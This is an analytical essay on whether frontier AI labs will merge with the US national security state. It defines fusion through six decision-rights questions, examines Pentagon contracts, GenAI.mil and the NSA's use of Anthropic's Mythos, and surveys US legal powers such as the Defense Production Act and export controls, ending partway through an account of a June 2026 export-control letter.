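# Will frontier AI labs merge with national security states, and who would control the result?

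## The two forecasts: labs as independent powers or labs inside the state

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are private businesses with investors and paying customers, but their models are now used for work that governments have long regarded as their own, such as finding weaknesses in a rival's computer networks. Some forecasters expect the labs to become powers independent of any state. Others expect lab–state fusion, in which governments draw the labs in through defence partnerships, joint projects or ownership, until a company and a state share the main decisions about frontier AI and neither can easily leave.

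Private development of such a strategic technology is unusual. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, all of which involved the state far more. One could conclude that AI is overdue for similar state involvement, or that it is a different sort of technology. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) supports the second view, arguing that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

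### What a lab holds, and what a state holds

A lab's most valuable possession is its models' weights, the long lists of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computers can run the model without the lab's consent, so theft is a serious worry. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US military, that labs may be unable to protect their weights from determined foreign states without government help. Even a lab that wants nothing to do with the military may therefore want its protection.

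Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models, is harder to steal and much easier to find. It also belongs less fully to the labs, which rely heavily on a few large cloud companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a June 2026 case in which Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted US officials to a way around the safeguards on an Anthropic model. It suggests that cloud companies may end up as regulators of a kind. The US government has little suitable compute. In a letter on the subject, OpenAI complained that the federal government had underinvested and named one exception, the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers ran OpenAI's o3 model for national security work.

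A government that seized a lab's buildings would not acquire the engineers and researchers who know how to build the next model, because they can resign. They can also object while still employed. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed an online letter urging their bosses to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

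The national security state is a country's military, intelligence and security agencies, together with the executive that directs them. In the United States, it includes the president, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks. The term is narrower than "the government" because it excludes bodies such as consumer regulators and tax offices, which can put heavy pressure on a lab without bringing it closer to the armed forces.

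Both forecasts depend on the expectation that AI will replace skilled people rather than just help them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all of it. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, including ordinary software, so the term may have that broader meaning in American documents.

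### Independence, absorption, or plain regulation

The forecast of independent labs usually begins with AI good enough to do the lab's own research. A company with such a system improves its models faster than outsiders can examine them. It sells the equivalent of a vast skilled workforce to every industry, and then to ministries and armed forces. The government finds its laws hard to enforce against the company, because a penalty severe enough to matter would interrupt services the government needs, and because officials get most of their knowledge of the technology from the company. The lab is then a de facto sovereign, a company that in practice answers to no state.

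Some early signs could be read as labs becoming independent powers. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue at nearly $47 billion in May 2026, a 47-fold increase since early 2025. The AI industry planned to spend at least $265 million on the midterm elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Washington wants to scrutinize the AI industry*). When an interviewer asked whether OpenAI's government contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI, Katherine Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, answered no: "We control which models we deploy". These signs fall well short of sovereignty, because rich companies routinely lobby and choose their customers while remaining subject to the courts.

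In the forecast of absorption, the state acts before the lab gets that far. In the Cairo Review's account, the government first demands visibility, through reporting rules and tests of new models. It then makes permission conditional, with a say over risky releases and who may use them. Next comes operational integration: classified versions of models, secure sites, priority access to chips and power, and a lab that depends on defence and intelligence money. The government seriously considers seizing the lab only if these measures fall short or after a crisis.

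*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a more abrupt route, a US "National Project" that would absorb friendly AI developers and block hostile ones. One reason it gives for such a project is that advanced AI could otherwise weaken the government's control of society and its monopoly on violence. On this reasoning, the two forecasts are linked, because the more plausible it seems to officials that labs could become independent powers, the more reason they have to absorb them.

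Not everyone who expects the state to intervene thinks it would take ownership of the labs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls nationalization, the transfer of a company or its assets to the state, very unlikely in the United States because of the cost, the legal challenges, and the government's lack of both the capacity and the ideology for it. It considers a public-private partnership, in which the companies still make a profit, more likely, partly because the government would want willing partners. Evidence against nationalization therefore doesn't by itself show that labs and the state won't merge.

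Labs could also remain private and powerful under close supervision, as banks, airlines and drug makers have, without merging with the military. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a case for regulating frontier AI, all within five weeks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The White House has been less enthusiastic about regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the order and accord were launched in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

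That preference for light regulation could bring labs and the state closer together. When a government regulates an industry, it writes rules for every firm and leaves each to run itself within them. Without such rules, it has to settle matters case by case, in private, with a handful of executives, and the habit of settling things together would be a large part of fusion.

### Where the idea of a merger came from

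An early version came in May 2023, when the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The project would have brought the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety protocols.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia went further while he chaired the Senate intelligence committee. At an AI conference in Washington, he wondered aloud whether merging OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and perhaps Amazon would better serve national security. He observed that the United States had not had "three Manhattan Projects, we had one". People who expect fusion like to quote this. It shows that the idea had reached a senator with access to the country's secrets, but it is weak evidence that he wanted a merger.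 In February 2026 his office's statement, *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic* (2026), accused the Pentagon of trying to bully a leading AI company. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan* that by July he was introducing a bill for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models. Such a bill would regulate private firms, which falls far short of merging them.

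In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that the US government would take charge of building AGI. Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made a related proposal in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

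The Commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority, and funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give items needed for AI development a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system for ranking defence orders. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before all others, so a chip maker with a full order book would have to serve the project first.

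Neither measure takes a lab into state ownership. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea forward, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through "contract vehicles with AI companies", with the details left to the executive branch. The mechanism is therefore procurement on a very large scale, not the secret desert city that the name suggests. It is also unclear what the government would have been buying. In a single sentence, the Commission defined AGI both as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which conflates AGI with superintelligence. The Commission's recommendation was not binding, but it made a forecast from the AI world respectable in Washington.

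Meanwhile, the labs were asking for closer ties with the state. Semafor reported that in letters to the Trump administration in early 2025, leading companies called for government investment in AI facilities and for the use of advanced models across federal departments. A large part of the dispute is whether a company can accept that much help from the state and remain independent of it.

### How speculation became politics in 2026

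Until 2026, according to the Cairo Review, the question of when a government would take a lab out of private control came up mostly among AI safety researchers, in classified discussions and in scenario exercises. That changed with a public dispute between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of its models, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from some or all defence work. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) called this use of the label unprecedented.

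Anthropic's own caution also provided an argument for state involvement. The company judged its Mythos model so good at finding software flaws that it released the model only to selected companies and organisations. Reports in June then suggested that the NSA was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review argues that a lab which restricts a model on such grounds has already conceded the central premise behind state control. That seems to overstate the concession, because the lab has accepted only that somebody must control access, and a civilian licensing body could fill that role as well as the Pentagon. Still, it is awkward for a company to argue that its product is too dangerous to sell freely but that it alone should decide who gets it.

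Financial proposals brought the debate to a wider public. In June, both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders showed interest in public stakes in AI companies. Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax paid in stock (Chalfant, 2026, *Debatable*). Soon afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that each leading AI company give a 5% stake to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warned his peers that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize". A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, which the Cairo Review interprets as a sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

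By the autumn the argument had reached the opinion pages, where writers on each side had quite different reasons. Adam Thierer argued against any government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, hoped that public ownership would align the models with democratic values instead of profit. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, called for expropriating the industry, in part because he saw it embedding itself in the "Security State". Public ownership doesn't require fusion with the national security state, since a fund could hold shares for citizens without involving the NSA.

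As of early December 2026 the US government has not nationalized any lab, and the Cairo Review's judgement that it is "not close to formal nationalization" still holds, but the government has become more involved in the labs' affairs. An executive order in June created a voluntary process for labs to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and that summer officials intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators sent a letter complaining of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the six companies that had signed the September accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed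 to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the accord carries no penalties, and names Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as chair of the task force that agreed the dates. The companies are therefore answering to the country's senior intelligence official, though for now they do so voluntarily.

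This leaves three questions. Is fusion more likely than labs escaping the state's control, once ordinary regulation is also considered as a possible outcome? If a lab and a state make decisions together, would the officials be in charge because they have legal authority and armed force, or would the company be in charge because its staff understand the models? And would the combined body concentrate power more than independent or regulated labs would? Answering one does not settle the others. Fusion could be likely and still leave the company in charge, or it could put elected officials firmly in command and be more dangerous for that reason.

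## What counts as fusion, and how it differs from defence contracting

How likely fusion is depends a good deal on what counts as fusion. It has already happened if any large sale to the Pentagon counts, but it may never happen, at least in the United States, if only a government takeover does. Neither definition helps much in working out who holds power, because someone could know all of a company's customers and shareholders without knowing who makes its decisions. For example, Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) notes that the US government is now the largest shareholder of the chip maker Intel. That stake alone doesn't establish who chooses what Intel makes.

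The Cairo Review treats formal seizure as only the extreme end of a continuum. It emphasises who has custody of the models, who has authority over their release, and who holds the final decision rights, meaning the power to settle a given question. Decision rights are a better basis for defining fusion than ownership.

### Six questions

1. Who chooses what to train? This choice largely determines what the lab will be able to do a year later. A customer who pays for a special version of an existing model has not acquired it.
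2. Who holds the weights? A lab and an agency can both have a copy. An agency that runs a model on its own machines can keep using it after a quarrel, but it won't get the next one.
3. Who decides on release? This includes delaying a model, limiting it to chosen customers and withdrawing it from sale.
4. Who decides the permitted uses?
5. Who appoints and dismisses the leaders? Whoever can replace the chief executive can usually get their way on everything else, given time.
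6. Can either side leave? A lab leaves by refusing further work, and a state leaves by finding another supplier. Leaving is hard if it would cripple the side that goes, or if the other side can punish it for going.

Under an ordinary contract, the company keeps the first five rights, except where the contract governs the buyer's own use of the product, and either side can leave when the contract ends. In fusion, the state takes or shares at least three of those five rights, and neither side can easily leave. A right is shared when neither side can decide the matter without the other's agreement. Each side is then a veto point, meaning a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a decision. Giving advice or money doesn't count as sharing a right unless it brings that power to veto.

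General laws don't count either. A law that forbids every company to sell to an embargoed country limits the labs, but it gives no official a part in any particular decision, unlike a rule that an official must approve each release of one company's models. Fusion also requires that the official belong to the national security state. A civilian licensing body with a say over releases would be a regulator. In the United States this line is blurry because the president also directs the civilian departments and can use them for national security purposes.

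### From a contract to state ownership

The loosest arrangement is a contract, in which a lab sells the government a product or service. In a regulated strategic industry, such as nuclear power, private firms run themselves but need licences and must admit inspectors. Under soft nationalization, officials gain control through many separate measures without taking ownership. In a consortium, a government directs or sponsors a joint project of several companies. How far the project binds them depends on its terms. For example, a company might contribute staff and chips but keep its commercial models out of the project.

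Government control goes further at a government laboratory such as Los Alamos, where the Department of Energy owns the site and sets the mission, while a contractor employs the scientists. Under full nationalization, the state owns the company and appoints its heads, so there is no longer a separate company that could leave.

The order is only rough, because a lab in a loose consortium could have more freedom than one under extensive soft nationalization. Fusion can begin well before the state owns anything, and with soft nationalization it is hardest to tell whether fusion has begun.

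Cheng and Katzke (2024) develop the idea most fully in *Soft Nationalization*, written partly in reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of a single government AGI project. They expect officials to use one policy lever after another as national security concerns grow, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They list thirteen sets of levers, covering management, operations, security and finance, and order the levers in each set from light to heavy.

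The levers for managing a lab, for example, start with government advisers. A stronger one is a joint committee of officials and executives, like the War Industries Board of the First World War. The strongest are board seats and control over executive appointments, as with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. The levers for shareholding range from a minority stake, through a golden share (a small holding with a veto over major decisions), to a complete buyout. Other levers cover permission for large training runs, compute allocation, security clearances for researchers and the power to switch a model off.

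Cheng and Katzke give three reasons why officials would stop short of ownership. Policymakers would fear that the country would lose its lead if they removed competition, many of the labs belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, and the levers could deliver most of what the government wants with less trouble. A reader named Akash objected in the comments that these are reasons for treating AI as a normal technology. He expected the government to find a way around the economic and legal obstacles if it came to see superintelligence as defining the future of civilization.

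The reply to Akash was that ownership and control differ, and that the government probably wants control only over matters such as cyber operations, weapons and China's access to the technology. That explains why officials might be content with less than ownership, but it doesn't really answer Akash, who described a case where they want control over nearly everything.

Soft nationalization is too broad a term to settle whether a lab has merged with the state, since it covers both a duty to report incidents and a government-appointed chief executive. Two of the paper's scenarios show this range. In one, foreign governments lure away American researchers, and Washington responds with travel restrictions, liaison officers inside the labs and more money for joint research. The labs would still make all their main decisions. In the other, intelligence about Chinese drone swarms leads Washington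 to require labs to devote substantial resources to military AI. It also puts its representatives on their boards and requires permits for advanced chips. Officials would then help choose what to train and perhaps who leads the labs, which is close to fusion.

The list also covers only what a state does to a lab, but fusion can give a lab power inside the state too, for instance when an agency cannot run an operation without the company's engineers. Some levers would not be visible. Another commenter wondered whether the government could get the equivalent of full nationalization through informal, unannounced means. The six questions have the same problem, because a private phone call can work as a veto without leaving any trace in a contract.

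The three stages in the Cairo Review's forecast are easier to match to particular rights. In the first, visibility, the lab reports to officials but still makes its own decisions, so no rights are transferred. The second, conditional permission, gives the state some of the rights over release and permitted uses. The third, operational integration, mainly makes it harder for either side to leave, because the lab comes to rely on the state and the agencies build their work around its models.

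On this account, four things could push Washington into that last stage or beyond it: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run or release that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Military dependence is both a cause and a result of integration, so each could increase the other without anyone having planned it.

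### Four hard cases

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The money was for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) gives the term as two years. Even if the Pentagon spent the full amount, Anthropic would receive $100 million a year, about 0.2% of the annualized revenue it had reached by May 2026.

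These were ordinary contracts. The office described its approach as "commercial-first", and nothing it announced gave officials a vote on the next general model, custody of the weights, or a say over public releases or company leaders. The contracts set the permitted uses. Either side could leave, as the Pentagon and Anthropic showed when they fell out over those uses in early 2026, though the supply chain risk designation that followed was much harsher than what a supplier normally faces when it loses a customer.

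GenAI.mil is a harder case because of its size. The Pentagon launched this portal in December 2025 to give its whole workforce access to commercial models. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that officials intended it for organisational, intelligence and warfighting uses. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to start using it (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The portal offered only Google's Gemini until 31 August 2026, when it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Fortune (2026) put the number of users at 1.7 million by then, out of a workforce of 3 million. By late September, more than 2 million people were using it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

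Heavy use by soldiers doesn't give the Pentagon control over a lab, any more than it would over the maker of a word processor. The labs train the models and, as far as is known, keep the weights. The three products are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. This standard applies to the computers that host a model and gives the customer no rights over the model.

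The Pentagon decides what appears on its own portal, GenAI.mil. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February that ChatGPT would be added, but staff had to wait more than six months for it. The delay did not affect what OpenAI could release to everyone else.

Permitted uses are more contentious. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* reports that the Pentagon demanded the right to put any model it bought to use for all "lawful purposes", a demand that kept Anthropic's Claude off the portal. A buyer that insists on such terms is trying to decide alone how it uses the product. An official also told DefenseScoop that the department wanted to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier. With three suppliers, it can leave one fairly easily, but leaving all three would be harder.

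In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had earlier run research at OpenAI. The commissions changed none of the six answers, although executives in uniform look more like fusion than a software portal does. The companies still chose their own models, uses and leaders, and could still refuse military work. An officer who is also an executive may carry ideas and loyalties in both directions. To count as fusion, though, such a tie would need to give the same person real authority on both sides, as at the Emirati company G42, whose chairman is also his country's national security adviser.

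The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos comes closest. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using the model even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had blacklisted Anthropic. Anthropic was still choosing who got access at that point, and had admitted about 40 organisations. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that by June the company had placed around six engineers inside the agency to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. It is unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up and customised the model.

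The contract, which the New York Times described while the two sides were finalising it, bars the agency from using the model on Americans' data and omits the "any lawful use" wording (The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*). A private company thus obtained a limit on what an intelligence agency may do with its product, and the White House wanted to reuse the contract as a template. The agency had a practical reason to accept, because it did not have enough of the newest chips to run other companies' current models on its classified networks, while Mythos could run on the older chips it had. If the model runs on the agency's own machines, a copy of the weights is presumably there too, regardless of who controls it under the contract.

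The right to release a model has moved furthest. In June the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to pull back its most advanced models, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 (Defense One, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Anthropic restored Mythos to selected organisations only after the government gave permission (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). During those weeks, a release needed the consent of both the company and the state. But another part of the state exercised the veto, and the NSA, which relied on the model, seems to have suffered from it.

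| | 2025 Pentagon agreements | GenAI.mil | Army reserve commissions | NSA use of Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to train? | Lab | Lab | Lab | Anthropic, whose engineers help the agency adapt the model |
| Who holds the weights? | Lab | Lab, as far as is known | Lab | Anthropic, probably with a copy on agency machines |
| Who decides on release? | Lab | Lab for the public, Pentagon for its portal | Lab | Anthropic at first, then both in June 2026 |
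| Who decides permitted uses? | Contract terms | Contract terms, with the Pentagon demanding all lawful uses | Lab | Contract terms, with a limit that protects Americans' data |
| Who appoints the leaders? | Lab | Lab | Lab | Anthropic |
| Can either side leave? | Yes, though Anthropic paid for it | Yes, with three suppliers | Yes | Hard for the agency until it has newer chips |
| Result | Contract | Very large contract | Personal tie | Closest to fusion, but short of it |

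None of these four arrangements is fusion, although the Cairo Review's judgement that soft nationalization is "already underway" is reasonable. Even in the Mythos case, release was the only decision that had clearly become shared. The agency's dependence may not last either, since The Decoder reports that the White House has approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to Congress.

### Defence firms already depend on the state

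A sceptic could say that all this describes Lockheed Martin. The Pentagon sets the requirements for the company's F-35 fighter and paid for most of its development. The US government decides which foreign air forces may buy it, and neither side could end the relationship without enormous damage. The company's board still picks its leaders, but the state has been putting more pressure on how contractors are run. Bloomberg Government reports that President Trump told defence contractors to stop buying back their own shares and to limit their chief executives' pay.

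The sceptic is largely right. By the six questions, the fighter business has been fused with the state, or very close to it, for decades. The Cairo Review expects frontier labs to end up much like today's defence industry, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. Fusion would therefore be a familiar arrangement, though new for a product like frontier AI.

A security decision about a frontier model is also a decision about what ordinary people may use, which is seldom true of a decision about fighter jets. A fighter jet has one purpose, while the same model might help both a child with homework and a military cyber unit. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the Pentagon's portal in April, the same software was also going to users across the federal government (Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026). The June export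 controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 also covered Fable 5, a version of that model offered to the public.

Sales to the public also give a lab more bargaining power with its government. A company whose only large customer is its own government can hardly refuse it for long, but a lab can give up a $200 million contract and stay in business. The nearest precedent is probably Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which sells to households and which armed forces have come to rely on. It suggests that a company with a large civilian market can still become very hard for a military to replace.

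Officials also start out relying on an AI lab's account of what its general model can do. The Pentagon can write a specification for an aircraft and have its own pilots check the result, but no one writes a full specification for a general model. The lab trains the model and then tests it to find out what it can do.

Both sides have advantages. In June Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Defense One reported that a US official disputed this, telling The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised security test of internal networks. In either case, the agency was learning about the model on networks that the model's maker would not ordinarily be allowed to see.

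## US legal powers over labs, and their use on model releases in 2026

In June 2026, officials used a 2018 export statute to gain a veto over Anthropic's releases. Several other statutes would also give them power over a lab. Most of these let the government block something, such as a sale or a foreign investment. Unusually, the Defense Production Act also lets the government order a company to do work. This difference matters for fusion because a government that can only block a lab still depends on the lab's willingness to build what the government wants.

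### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. Title I lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before others, and is the basis for the DX rating that the US-China Commission proposed for AI suppliers. A company that receives a "rated" order normally has to accept it, on its usual terms of sale. The Act's definition of national defence includes energy production and critical infrastructure as well as weapons, so it would probably cover frontier AI.

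Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or for one that it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A lab could argue that the first exception covers a version of its model without safeguards, and that the second covers a model only its own staff use. The government could answer that a model is the same product however the lab configures it. This dispute could arise in practice, since the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

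Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order that required labs to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but did not change the statute. Title VII also lets competitors make joint plans at the government's request and gives them a defence against antitrust suits, which would be useful to anyone assembling a consortium. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, as Congress has done dozens of times.

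### How allocating compute could stop a rival

Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. An allocation order can make a supplier reserve capacity for one purpose or cap the amount used for another. The Act defines facilities to include buildings and the services that go with them, which plausibly covers data centres.

Suppose a cloud company has 600,000 training chips and rents 200,000 to each of three labs. Training a new frontier model takes 90 days on 200,000 chips. The government adopts one lab's project and orders the cloud company to reserve 400,000 chips for it. The other two labs now have 100,000 each, so the same training run takes them 180 days, in which time the favoured project could complete four. If each rival also needs 80,000 of its chips to serve paying customers, the run would take 900 days on the remaining 20,000, and there would be little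 point in starting it.

No official has entered a building, bought shares or copied files. The Act shields the cloud company from damages if obeying the order makes it break a contract. The rival labs may get no compensation from the government either. During the First World War, the government took a steel maker's entire output for 1918, and a firm, Omnia, lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing because it had frustrated the contract without taking it. The Court did award compensation to a paper company in 1931, but that company held its own right to canal water that the government had diverted to generate electricity. A lab that leases a whole data centre might therefore have a better claim than one that rents cloud capacity by contract.

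The Act limits this power. Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs in another way without significant disruption. Commerce's rules also require it to spread the burden fairly among suppliers. As written, though, those rules protect the cloud companies rather than the labs that rent from them. Modern uses of allocation have been modest. In April 2020, for example, the federal disaster agency used it to keep masks and gloves in the country. Using the same power to choose a winner among AI labs would be a far larger step, and a president would have to defend it against companies with the money to challenge it in court.

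### Exports, emergencies, secrets and foreign investors

Export controls are quicker to use. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Commerce can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule.

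Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the law usually used to challenge agencies in court, so an opponent generally has to argue that officials exceeded their authority under the statute or violated the Constitution. Publication is a more practical limit on this power, because a developer no longer controls a model's weights once it has posted them online. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Labs that keep their weights private are therefore the most exposed to this power.

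The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. It is the basis for most US sanctions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, which suggests the law could also be used to restrict access to a model. But the emergency must involve a threat that comes largely from abroad, and an amendment forbids the president to use the law against "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a model's answers.

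The government has limited power to make a lab's research secret. Under a 1951 law it can order an inventor to keep an invention secret, but the order operates through the patent system, so a lab can avoid it by not applying for a patent. Officials can classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or if someone produced it for the government. Nuclear weapons are a major exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes much of the information about their design secret from the start, even if a private person worked it out. Congress has passed no such law for AI. A lab's research becomes secret mainly when the lab does it for the government, so officials can classify more of a lab's knowledge if it accepts more of this work.

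Foreign investment review applies when a lab raises money abroad. A committee led by the Treasury examines foreign purchases and some smaller stakes, and the president can block or undo a deal. Companies usually accept conditions to avoid that. For example, the government received a golden share when Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025. The committee would have nothing to review if a lab had only American investors, but training frontier models costs so much that few labs are likely to turn down foreign money.

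### The limits in the Constitution

In April 1952 President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress allowed the seizure. At the time, the Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Truman had not used its procedures, and Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

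Judges still use Justice Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown* as a guide. Under it, a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorisation, weakest when he acts against its will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. *Youngstown* is a serious obstacle to a president who wants to seize a lab by decree, but it gives a lab much less protection from an official who can cite a statute, even an old one.

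The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, even when the seizure is lawful. This probably applies to model weights, because the Supreme Court held in a 1984 case about the pesticide maker Monsanto that trade secrets can be property. But the Court also held that Monsanto had no claim over data it gave regulators in return for permission to sell its products, when it knew how they might use the data. A lab that voluntarily gives the government a model could weaken its own claim in the same way.

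A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, which programmers write partly for one another to read. That reasoning is harder to apply to model weights, which nobody writes line by line or can read. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should have First Amendment protections anyway. In older film censorship cases, those protections were a prompt decision, quick access to a judge, and a requirement that the censor justify a ban.

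No court has settled how these powers apply to frontier AI, including whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to make a lab train or alter a model, whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, whether weights are speech, and whether diverting a lab's rented compute is a taking. Courts may not rule soon, because a lab loses customers every week it is in a dispute with the government and so has good reason to settle. Until they do, officials' power is limited roughly to what the labs will tolerate.

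### A voluntary order, then a compulsory letter

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A lab may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get access first.

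Testing before release predates the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a civilian standards agency access to major models before and after release. The order gave an intelligence agency the job of deciding which models qualify, but the scheme covers nothing if the main developers decline to take part.

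Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration has relied on this denial ever since. The clause does not stop agencies from using licensing powers they already had, and section 5 preserves their existing legal authority.

Ten days later Commerce used such an authority. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 publicly with strong safeguards. It had also released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could access either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check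 users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

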